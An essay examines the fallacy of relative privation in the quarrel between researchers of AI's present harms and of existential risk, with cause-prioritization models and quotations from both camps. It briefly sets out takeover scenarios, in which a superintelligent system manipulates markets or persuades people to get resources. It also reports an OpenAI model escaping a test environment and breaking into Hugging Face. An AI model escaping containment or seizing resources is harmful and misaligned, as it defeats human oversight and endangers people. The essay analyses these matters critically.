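# The fallacy of relative privation in the dispute between AI's present harms and existential risk

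## What the fallacy is and how it entered the AI dispute

The fallacy of relative privation, or "not as bad as" fallacy, is the mistake of dismissing a concern because a worse problem exists. A parent commits it by telling a bullied child to stop complaining because other children are living through wars.

In arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), two groups accuse each other of something close to the fallacy of relative privation. Some researchers and campaigners work on present harms, the damage AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions, deepfakes and surveillance. Others work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Each group complains that the other dismisses a serious problem by pointing to a different one. They rarely use the fallacy's name and instead say "distraction", "minimizing" or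 "whataboutism".

### Two definitions

In *Whataboutisms* (*Informal Logic*, 2023), the philosopher Tracy Bowell writes that someone commits the fallacy of relative privation by rejecting an argument by pointing to another, more serious problem. Calling a complaint a "first world problem" can be an example. Bowell treats the fallacy as one variety of whataboutism, which means answering a point by raising another case ("what about X?").

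Bowell's example is a text message that a listener sent to a radio programme. The listener wrote that President Trump wanted to ban certain flavours of vape pods, then asked, "What about guns?" The listener may have thought that the ban would use up time and energy needed for gun control, or that legislators had no business regulating vaping, or may have had nothing against the ban and only wanted to complain about inaction on guns. If the point was that government should leave vaping alone because it had done nothing about guns, Bowell sees a false dilemma, since a government surely has the resources to deal with both. But Bowell also calls that reading uncharitable, and the message is too short to show which reading is right. Many posts about AI are hard to interpret for the same reason.

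Bo Bennett defines the term differently in *Relative Privation*, an entry in the popular handbook *Logically Fallacious*. Bennett describes the fallacy as making a situation look better or worse by comparing it with the best or worst case. In one example, someone tells the owner of a decrepit 1972 Chevy Nova to be happy with it because many people have no car. In another, a father scorns an A in physics because it is not an A+. Neither example is about where attention should go. Bennett calls the fallacy common on the Internet and reports finding no academic sources for it.

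Sources sometimes mix the two definitions. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for automatic fallacy detection, lists an "Appeal to Worse Problems" that fits Bowell's account, with the example "Why worry about littering when there are bigger problems like global warming?" But the logical form it gives matches Bennett's, and concludes that the lesser problem "is very good". People who dismiss littering because of global warming think it can wait or doesn't matter, not that it is very good. Bowell's definition applies to the AI dispute because the complaint there is about neglect.

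### What the argument leaves out

Written out, the inference is short:

1. B is worse than A.
2. Therefore A deserves no attention.

The argument's premise is about severity and its conclusion is about attention, so it needs further assumptions to connect them. One is the trade-off premise, that attention or money given to one problem comes at the expense of the other. Without it, a person can care about both, and the severity of B is no reason to drop A.

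The argument also depends on a claim about marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of effort rather than the size of the whole problem. Suppose cancer kills 10,000 people a year in a country and measles kills 500. A further million dollars would save 2 people if spent on cancer, where the cheap treatments are already funded, or 40 if spent on measles, where a vaccine exists and the clinics lack only refrigerators. The money would therefore do twenty times more good against measles, even though cancer kills twenty times as many people.

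Even if the numbers were better for cancer, they would show only where the next million should go. Each extra dollar usually does less good as spending grows. If the aim is to do the most good, measles should get nothing only if the last dollar spent on cancer still does more good than the first dollar spent on measles would. That condition is hard to meet, and people who dismiss a problem seldom try to show that it holds.

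The neurologist and blogger Steven Novella, in *Skepticism and the Fallacy of Relative Privation* (2016), identifies another hidden premise, that the importance of a problem is the only valid reason for working on it. Novella was answering the journalist John Horgan, who had criticized organized sceptics for pursuing quackery while wars went on. Novella replied that people also choose their work by expertise and by whether anyone else is already doing it. A society might well match its research funding to the size of its problems without every researcher moving to the most urgent one. Novella allows an exception when someone is actually choosing between competing interests with limited resources. This exception matters because a legislative committee with one free afternoon can't divide its labour the way seven billion people can.

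Much of the confusion in such disputes comes from treating three conclusions, each stronger than the last, as if they were the same. "B is worse than A" is a comparison. "B should come first" is a ranking, which requires both the trade-off premise and a claim about marginal value. "A should be ignored" is a dismissal, which requires the stronger condition about the last dollar. The fallacy concerns only dismissal. Someone can say that extinction would be worse than biased hiring software without dismissing the software as a problem. The same is true of someone who practises cause prioritization, which means ranking problems by how much good additional effort on each would do.

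### When "what about" is a fair question

Pointing to a worse problem can be a good argument. Bowell gives the example of the journalist Owen Jones, who asked in March 2020 why governments did not treat the climate crisis with the same urgency as coronavirus. The virus had then killed about 3,000 people, while air pollution killed seven million a year, according to the World Health Organization. Bowell reconstructs the argument roughly like this. Governments are acting urgently against the pandemic, and if they can act on that scale against one threat, they should do at least as much against a more serious one. The climate crisis is more serious and governments are not acting urgently on it, so they should.

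Jones argues for more effort on climate without arguing for less on the pandemic, and calls urgent action against the virus necessary. One can still dispute the premise that a government can do about one threat what it can do about another, but that would not show that the argument is fallacious.

Whether two goods really compete can also depend on who is choosing. Bowell thinks the pandemic refrain "what about the economy?" posed a false dilemma when people addressed it to governments, which could protect both lives and livelihoods to some degree. Bowell grants that the dilemma was real for a worker without sick pay.

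*Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) defends the question differently, treating "what about" as a challenge to an unjustified bias. In its main example, a courtroom scene from the television drama *The Good Wife*, a wedding planner has refused a gay couple on religious grounds. The opposing lawyer brings up the planner's past weddings for divorced people, whom the same religion condemns. The lawyer is conveying a suspicion that the stated reason is not the real one, not asking the planner to turn divorcees away too. Barceló Aspeitia holds that such a challenge is legitimate when it is rational to suspect a bias that looks unjustified, and that otherwise it derails the discussion. Because suspicion takes less evidence than belief, this condition is fairly easy to meet.

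A researcher who professes concern for all of humanity but never mentions people jailed because of faulty software may owe an explanation, though "I have one career and I know about a different problem" might be enough. Barceló Aspeitia, in a 2016 blog post reposted as *Whataboutisms, Exclusion and Silencing* (2022), makes an exception for omissions that are a "natural and undifferentiated effect of limited resources". O'Connell, in *Whataboutery* (2020), likewise concludes that whataboutery is not always a fallacy, and that when it is, it is a red herring.

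Bowell argues that the move, when unfair, harms the speaker and the audience as well as the argument. If someone proposes a scholarship for an underserved group and is asked "What about white males?", they have to spend time answering a charge of bias, and they lose credibility with the audience, which stops treating them as a source of reasons. The audience then misses something it had good reason to believe. Bowell is writing about replies to social justice movements, where prejudice may already have lowered the speaker's standing. She argues from examples and does not measure how audiences react. The same mechanism would work just as well against someone who warns of extinction and is told to stop distracting people.

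Showing that an argument commits the fallacy of relative privation defeats that argument, but its conclusion may still be true. Flavoured vapes, for example, may be a poor use of a legislature's time for reasons unrelated to guns.

All this gives a test of four questions for any argument that sets one problem against another:

1. **Is the comparison true?** B may be less severe than the speaker supposes, or much less likely.
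2. **Do the problems compete?** If so, for what, and in whose budget or working day?
3. **What would the next unit of effort achieve** on each problem?
4. **Does the conclusion go beyond the premises?** A speaker who has shown only that B is worse has no right to conclude that A should be ignored.

### The quarrel becomes public

The two camps are usually called "AI ethics", which works on present harms, and "AI safety", which works on existential risk. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) attributes the difference mostly to emphasis, since both fields want AI to turn out well for society. Relations were already poor in November 2022. That month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought the two terms nearly synonymous, but had since learned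 that the two communities "despise each other".

The wider public heard of the dispute in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures. Researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks replied angrily, arguing that it gave speculative dangers too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. In May, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström writes that a surge of similar complaints followed the two texts.

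Strictly speaking, leaving a problem out is not the fallacy. A signatory who never mentions biased software may deserve criticism for neglecting it, but has not argued that anyone else should ignore it.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the grievances on both sides, using the capitalized labels "Ethics" and "Alignment" for the two stereotypes. Ethics accuses Alignment of

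- assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence,
- drawing its members from a narrow, privileged and mostly white male group,
- resting on a corrupt ideology,
- taking more than its share of money and influence, and
- belittling people who have spent careers on algorithmic harm.

Alignment replies that Ethics rejects the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, resorts to insults, punishes people for raising concerns in good faith, and lumps distinct ideas together to discredit them.

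Most of these disputes are about evidence, motives and manners, and would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly about priorities. The fallacy could arise in two of the complaints. Some in Alignment worry that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This is a claim about marginal value, that reducing those harms is worth nothing if the larger catastrophe happens. Some in Ethics object that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation and draws funding and regulators away from present harms. This distraction argument rests on the trade-off premise. So each camp tends to supply a different one of the two missing premises, but needs both. Online the exchange can be much cruder. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post, lists the single word "Whataboutism" among its answers to the distraction argument.

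One side may be more hostile than the other. Häggström, who openly sympathizes mostly with AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but reports that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Bristow and colleagues also record the opposite complaint, that people in Alignment have dismissed present harms as "pet issues".

A larger count is consistent with Häggström's reading, though it also suggests that the quarrel is small. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers openly set out to discredit the other side, 26 of them from AI ethics and 6 from AI safety. The scoring involves a good deal of judgement. When the two researchers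 scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and it rose after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also found separation when they mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers, with 83% of collaborations staying within one field.

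Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two camps a caricature, which they describe only because it shapes the debate. The labels are also misleading, since "near term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and keeping "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it harms. Many researchers hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and the debate also includes others, such as open-source developers, investors and people who want AI built faster. Both camps think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between them to one question of fact, how likely AI is to escape human control. People who answer it differently will also disagree about whether the comparison between the two problems is true, even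 if neither has made a mistake in logic.

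## The charge against those who put extinction first

Critics say that people who put extinction first make present harms look small by comparing them with something larger. In *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini objected to people "minimizing existing AI harms" by saying that hypothetical existential harms are more important. She argued that this shifts resources and lawmakers' attention away from people AI is already hurting.

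Buolamwini's research is about those people. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru found that facial recognition software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). In 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because of a false facial recognition match and held her for 11 hours.

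Buolamwini's point about resources is the distraction argument. Her point about minimizing is close to an accusation of relative privation, but it is correct only about speakers who dismiss present harms, not about those who rank them second to extinction.

### For whom is a harm existential?

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the same complaint in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as threats that "demand global action". She then turned to other threats that "to many people, also feel existential". If an old man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with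 explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

Harris wanted the term "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals, and was not telling anyone to stop worrying about bioweapons.

But her questions rely on two senses of "existential". In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk threatens to kill its targets or permanently cripple their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for one person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence.

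Under this scheme, a man sent to prison for life because of faulty software suffers a terminal harm of personal scope. Harris is right that this may be the worst thing that ever happens to him, and Bostrom had already allowed for that. But her question is about intensity, while people who put extinction first are mostly talking about scope. She gives a good reason not to let the word "existential" make other harms sound mild, but she doesn't show that his imprisonment is as large a harm as human extinction.

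### What Hinton said about Gebru

The remark that drew the most anger came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Google and Gebru had parted ways in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says the company fired her, and Google says she resigned. When CNN's Jake Tapper raised the matter, Hinton said that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

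Taken alone, the remark is a comparison of severity, and in the technical sense of "existential" it is close to a truism, since biased software doesn't threaten to kill everyone. But Rolling Stone India presents it as Hinton's answer to a question about why he had not spoken up for a colleague, and it is a poor answer to that question. Whether Google treated Gebru fairly doesn't depend on whether her subject was the gravest one, and a listener could reasonably hear a brush-off. Hinton later gave the magazine a different explanation, that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and that people he trusted disagreed about her departure.

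The magazine also asked whether he stood by the comparison. Hinton replied that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". He ranked the replacement of humans as the greater threat but explicitly did not dismiss the present harms. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted the sentence without its last 14 words, the ones about urgency, and calls the cut malicious. Whatever the motive, the cut removed the words that show Hinton was not dismissing those harms. In a talk that Innovation Leader reported, Hinton went through six concerns about AI, starting with bias and discrimination.

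His critics also objected to his record. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics work until the company forced her out too, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" to jump past the discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography that AI was already spreading. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, recalled in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies when she was organizing Google's workers. Both complaints concern what Hinton did and left out, so they may be fair even if his ranking is correct.

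### "Mere ripples"

The sentence critics quote most from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* follows a list of disasters that includes Chernobyl, the two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. Bostrom writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of these are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they have not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the fate of the species.

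In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres argues that longtermism trivializes past atrocities and gives people a "moral excuse" to minimize future ones. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously and often matter most.

In context, Bostrom is making a narrower point about why humanity might be bad at handling existential risks. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. A few paragraphs earlier, he writes that calling a risk endurable is "not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and he describes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as extremely horrible. In the passage itself, he compares harms in language that many readers will find cold, but he does not conclude that anyone should neglect wars or epidemics.

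Other statements that Torres quotes are harder to defend. Bostrom warned in a later work against frittering away resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited resources, called this "harsh language" to use about donations to the global poor. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, one can "in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, treating them as little more than tie-breakers.

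In practice this would come close to dismissal, since a wrongful arrest in 2023 falls well within the first hundred years. It isn't quite the fallacy, because Greaves and MacAskill supply the missing premise. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one part in a hundred million, is worth a million lives in expectation. If the cut is also cheap, few other projects would do as much good for the money. Anyone who doubts the hundred trillion, or doubts that people can tell when they have reduced a risk by so little, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

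Some longtermists have moved away from such arguments. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a forum post, concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" and calls this kind of calculation very counterintuitive. It favors resting the case on larger probabilities, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

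### Deck chairs and more recent examples

The image of rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic goes further than anything Hinton said, but Bristow and colleagues quote no one saying it. They use it to paraphrase the worry of a stereotyped camp. They also apply it only to people who deal *solely* with algorithmic harms, so the complaint is about neglecting extinction.

Taken literally, comparing work on AI's present harms to moving deck chairs on a sinking ship dismisses that work, because nobody aboard should spend a minute on the chairs. The comparison fits only if the ship is sure to sink and the people moving chairs could be mending the hull. A wrongful arrest hurts someone whether or not a catastrophe follows, and if none does, that person may live with the consequences for decades.

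The investor Peter Thiel complained in 2014 that climate change was getting far too much public attention and AI far too little. Torres quotes the remark in Current Affairs as another sign of longtermist influence. Thiel's claim is about marginal value, and someone could agree with it and still want a great deal of work on climate.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarizes the pessimists' scenario, in its own words, as one in which the possibility of human extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". This ranks that possibility far above the other problems in size, but size alone doesn't show what should happen to them. AlgorithmWatch also reports a better argument from the scenario's proponents: people could not respond fast enough once a superintelligent system had turned on them. If so, prevention would have to come early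 or not at all, whereas a court can still release a wrongly jailed man next year. That is a reason to start work on extinction risk now, though the jailed man could fairly object that waiting another year harms him.

Writers on extinction risk sometimes guard against the charge by making clear that they do not dismiss present harms. An essay in Works in Progress leaves out discrimination, fairness and privacy as beyond its scope, but adds that this does not mean they are unimportant, "on the contrary". Volunteers who helped write the 2023 statement on extinction replied in TIME to the complaint that it distracted from present harms. They listed human rights abuses and systemic discrimination among AI's ongoing problems, and called the choice between these and later risks a "false dichotomy".

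### Choosing where the next unit goes

The best reply to Buolamwini's charge comes from cause prioritization. People who practise it usually compare problems on three factors:

- **Scale** is the good that solving a given share of the problem would do.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage increase that one more dollar or worker represents, which is large when few people are working on the problem.

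Multiplying these together gives the value of an extra dollar or worker. Suppose that solving B would do ten times as much good as solving A, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve the same small share of either problem. If B already receives $100 million a year and A receives $2 million, another $1 million is a 1% increase for B and a 50% increase for A. The money would do roughly five times as much good if spent on A, even though A is the smaller problem.

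Scale is only one of the three factors, so a problem can rank low without being small. The ranking can also change as money arrives or circumstances shift. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, for example, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) observes that longtermists now give more weight than they once did to AI risks other than extinction. She lists several possible reasons, including that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) looks more promising and that concern about American governance has grown. She also suspects that social influences played a part. The risks she has in mind are not necessarily the present harms that worry Buolamwini.

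A small model makes the difference between ranking and dismissal exact. Someone has 100 units of effort to divide between problems A and B. Spending *a* units on A and *b* units on B does this much good:

√*a* + 3√*b*

The same amount of effort does three times as much good on B as on A. The square roots represent diminishing returns, where each unit of effort achieves less than the one before.

| Units to A | Units to B | Good done |
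|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the best split, moving a little effort either way gains nothing. The marginal value of effort is 1/(2√*a*) on A and 3/(2√*b*) on B. These are equal when *b* is nine times *a*, so A gets 10 units and B gets 90. Giving B everything is worse because the last unit given to B adds only about 0.15, while the first unit given to A adds 1.

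Now suppose the effort is split evenly and one more unit becomes available. It would add about 0.07 if spent on A and about 0.21 if spent on B, so it should go to B. A prioritizer who says so ranks B first without claiming that A deserves nothing, since even the best split gives A a tenth of the total. A single donor whose gift is small relative to the total might rightly give all of it to B and still think it would be a mistake for everyone's money to go there.

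If returns were constant, so that the good done was *a* + 3*b*, B should get all 100 units. B is three times as important in both versions, but A gets 10 units in one and nothing in the other. So "B is worse" doesn't justify giving A nothing unless the speaker also makes a claim about how returns change with spending.

The model may overstate how much A should get. Its square roots make the first small amount of effort on any problem extremely productive, so A always gets a share. That share shrinks quickly as B's weight grows. If B counts for ten times as much as A instead of three, A gets about 1% of the effort, and if B counts for a hundred times as much, A gets about 0.01%. Longtermists who multiply by trillions of future people use far larger weights. Cause prioritization is a good defense of Hinton, who ranks extinction first and also wants urgent work on bias. It is a much weaker defense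 of someone whose weights leave almost nothing for present harms, and that person has to defend the weights.

### Who sets the weights

Several critics doubt that the people ranking these risks can weigh them fairly. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. As a result, she said, they come to think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Whittaker saw the same attitude in Hinton's remark on CNN, which she paraphrased as "Those aren't existential to me".

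A ranking can be correct even if the person making it is rich. Whittaker also thinks the danger from superintelligent machines is largely made up, and if she is right about that, the ranking is wrong no matter who proposes it. But the objection does have force against the weights used in the ranking, because nobody can measure them. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the Alignment camp, which seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They find egalitarian or prioritarian values in the Ethics camp. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off.

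In the model, if the victims of problem A are already badly off and a prioritarian counts every benefit to them double, A's share of the best split rises from 10 units to about 31, even though the facts about the two problems have not changed. A committee of people who have never feared a false match might not think to give those benefits extra weight.

Some prioritizers accept part of this. In a comment on the reply to Torres, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge agreed that a community drawn overwhelmingly from one background should not steer efforts to shape the long-term future. The co-director wrote that such a community would probably miss important values and that its plans would lack legitimacy. But the co-director also objected bitterly to Torres's habit of linking longtermists to white supremacy, saying it made discussion impossible.

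### What the victims are owed

Counting benefits double still weighs a wrongly arrested woman's interests against other people's. Another objection is that she has a claim of justice that a larger total benefit elsewhere does not cancel. If police jail someone because of faulty software, they owe that person release, an apology and probably money. They can't refuse to pay because the money would do more good funding research on AI takeover, just as a debtor can't give money to charity instead of repaying a lender. On this view, cause prioritization applies only to what is left after everyone has met their obligations.

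*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* defends the prioritizers by arguing that future people have claims of justice too. They are the moral equals of people alive today, but they cannot vote or resist those who impose burdens on them. The post adds that most longtermists began by working against extreme poverty or factory farming and feel the conflict keenly, but must still choose among many tragedies because their time and money are limited.

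This works well for harms such as pollution, which real people will one day suffer. It works less well for extinction because, on many views of what wronging someone involves, people who never exist cannot be wronged. Häggström suggests a simpler argument, that AI might kill people who are alive now, within years. He still accepts the longtermist case, but for this reason no longer likes to use it in public. People alive now have claims too. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines at one in ten. If such a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing that chance by a hundredth of its size would save eight million of them in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. This figure depends on Ord's estimate, which many in AI ethics would reject outright.

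Even if the estimate is right, the police still have their duty. When returns diminish, a prioritizer can accept that duty and still do almost as much good. Suppose justice requires 20 of the 100 units in the model to go to A, twice what the best split would give it. The total good done falls from 31.6 to 31.3, or about 1%. Under constant returns, the same obligation would reduce the total more, from 300 to 260.

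## The charge against those who put present harms first

People who work on extinction risk make the same accusation in reverse. When they warn that AI could kill everyone and someone replies "what about the real harms?", they complain that the reply dismisses one problem by pointing to another.

The charge of relative privation doesn't quite fit that reply, since hardly anyone thinks wrongful arrests are worse than the death of every human being. People who make the distraction argument usually rely instead on the belief that extinction is very unlikely.

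### Where the fallacy's name turns up

The term "relative privation" is rare in the AI dispute and turns up mainly in online comments. In one thread, a commenter doubted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive for decades, if ever. The commenter argued that people should spend their limited time on more pressing problems. Another commenter called this relative privation, arguing that extinction is worth discussing even if it is unlikely. The first replied that the fallacy is to dismiss a problem, and that a crew that patches a sinking ship's hull before repairing its engine is only deciding what to do first. This is right about the fallacy, but the comparison assumes that present harms are more urgent, which is what the two were arguing about.

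The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists replies to the distraction argument, including "Whataboutism" and the claim that the argument "itself is a distraction from the real issue of possible extinction". Another reply is to ask what could be more harmful than extinction. Anyone who used that question to end a conversation about biased software would commit the fallacy of relative privation.

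Published replies tend to use other words. In 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a version of the distraction argument in the Washington Post. The blogger Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, summed up the main flaw as "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later". That would plainly be a mistake, since harm today is no evidence of safety tomorrow. But it differs from relative privation, which is a mistake about what deserves attention rather than about what will happen.

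### Is extinction unlikely?

The distraction argument usually combines three claims: that extinction is unlikely, that AI companies gain from talk of it, and that the talk diverts attention from present harms. Any of them could be true without the others.

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most detailed early case that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but "extremely unlikely", in the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would want to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy without them. Getting to that point would take many steps, and people could intervene at each one.

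Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, answer that most of these checkpoints come too late. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might make money on financial markets or talk people into giving it what it lacks. They think the promising time to intervene is before anyone builds such a system.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender were more dismissive in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called extinction by AI imaginary and described language models as "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. The second description has become harder to defend. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who also worries about distraction, told Mills (2026) that AI "is a superhuman researcher at this point" (*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the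 attention" from immediate threats*).

A sceptic can grant that AI is very capable and still doubt that it will kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he expects superintelligent machines eventually but has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile one would get from wanting people dead to killing them all. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

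The science writer Philip Ball objects that nobody asked Hubinger where the number came from. He says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that it seems "plucked out of thin air". Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton, asked about the same estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, called it "not unreasonable". Ball wants to move the argument from probabilities to framing, because he thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate and decided who counts as an expert. He may be right about the industry, but a risk can be large even if the debate about it is badly framed.

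### Who gains from the talk?

*Nature* made the second claim in a 2023 editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it. They said this competition helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also complained that company executives and technologists dominated the conversation while other communities were left out.

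Gebru goes further and describes the warnings as self-serving. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs, AI Researcher Timnit Gebru Says* (Goodman, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which she accused technology leaders of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so as to avoid liability under existing laws. She called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Two days before the interview, AI executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. The signing fits Gebru's account, but it doesn't show that the standards were voluntary because of talk of extinction.

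Gebru's account can be hard to test. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the rhetoric as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Either claim could be true, but if selling shares and not selling them both count as evidence for the same motive, it is hard to say what would count against it.

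Other critics' objections don't depend on the companies being insincere. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and Marcus thinks that at least some companies do fear the technology. But Marcus argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hand over billions more each time. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, likewise calls the talk "highly convenient" whatever the executives believe, and notes that the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during those warnings. A few days of share prices are weak evidence about venture capital, but the fall suggests that such warnings can also frighten investors.

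AI companies can also gain from the opposite message. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, among the people making the distraction argument; he said that current problems deserved full attention. A locksmith gains from talk of burglary, but that gain isn't evidence of how common burglary is. If the companies profit from warnings of extinction, people have a good reason to check those warnings against someone with less at stake, but not to conclude that they are false.

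### Does the talk divert attention?

The third claim is the trade-off premise applied to AI. Richards and colleagues defend it by noting that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Mollick similarly argues that if the public panic about AI becomes "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else, including how to keep AI from replacing workers when it could help them.

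A policy designed for one problem can also make another harder to solve. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly. These make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control, but they may make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies. In that case the two concerns conflict even if both get plenty of attention.

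Ball describes another kind of diversion, in which talk of dangerous machines shifts blame from the companies that build them. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. News reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but people who fear losing control of AI also worry about companies that make such mistakes, so both camps have a reason to want better security.

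In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander grants that the argument about attention "potentially makes sense" for someone who thinks near-term risks are bigger. He then asks how readers would treat similar arguments on other subjects, beginning with police brutality. Few people would tell a campaigner against police violence to stop because the campaign distracts from police corruption. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI but not the one about the police needs to explain the difference. An obvious possibility is that they consider police violence real and extinction by AI a fantasy.

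### The argument written out

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from its popular versions, roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislation on future AI.
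2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Their main objection to the first premise is that other causes explain the effects better. Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT could account for the investment and the worry. Executives also dominate policy debates in tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

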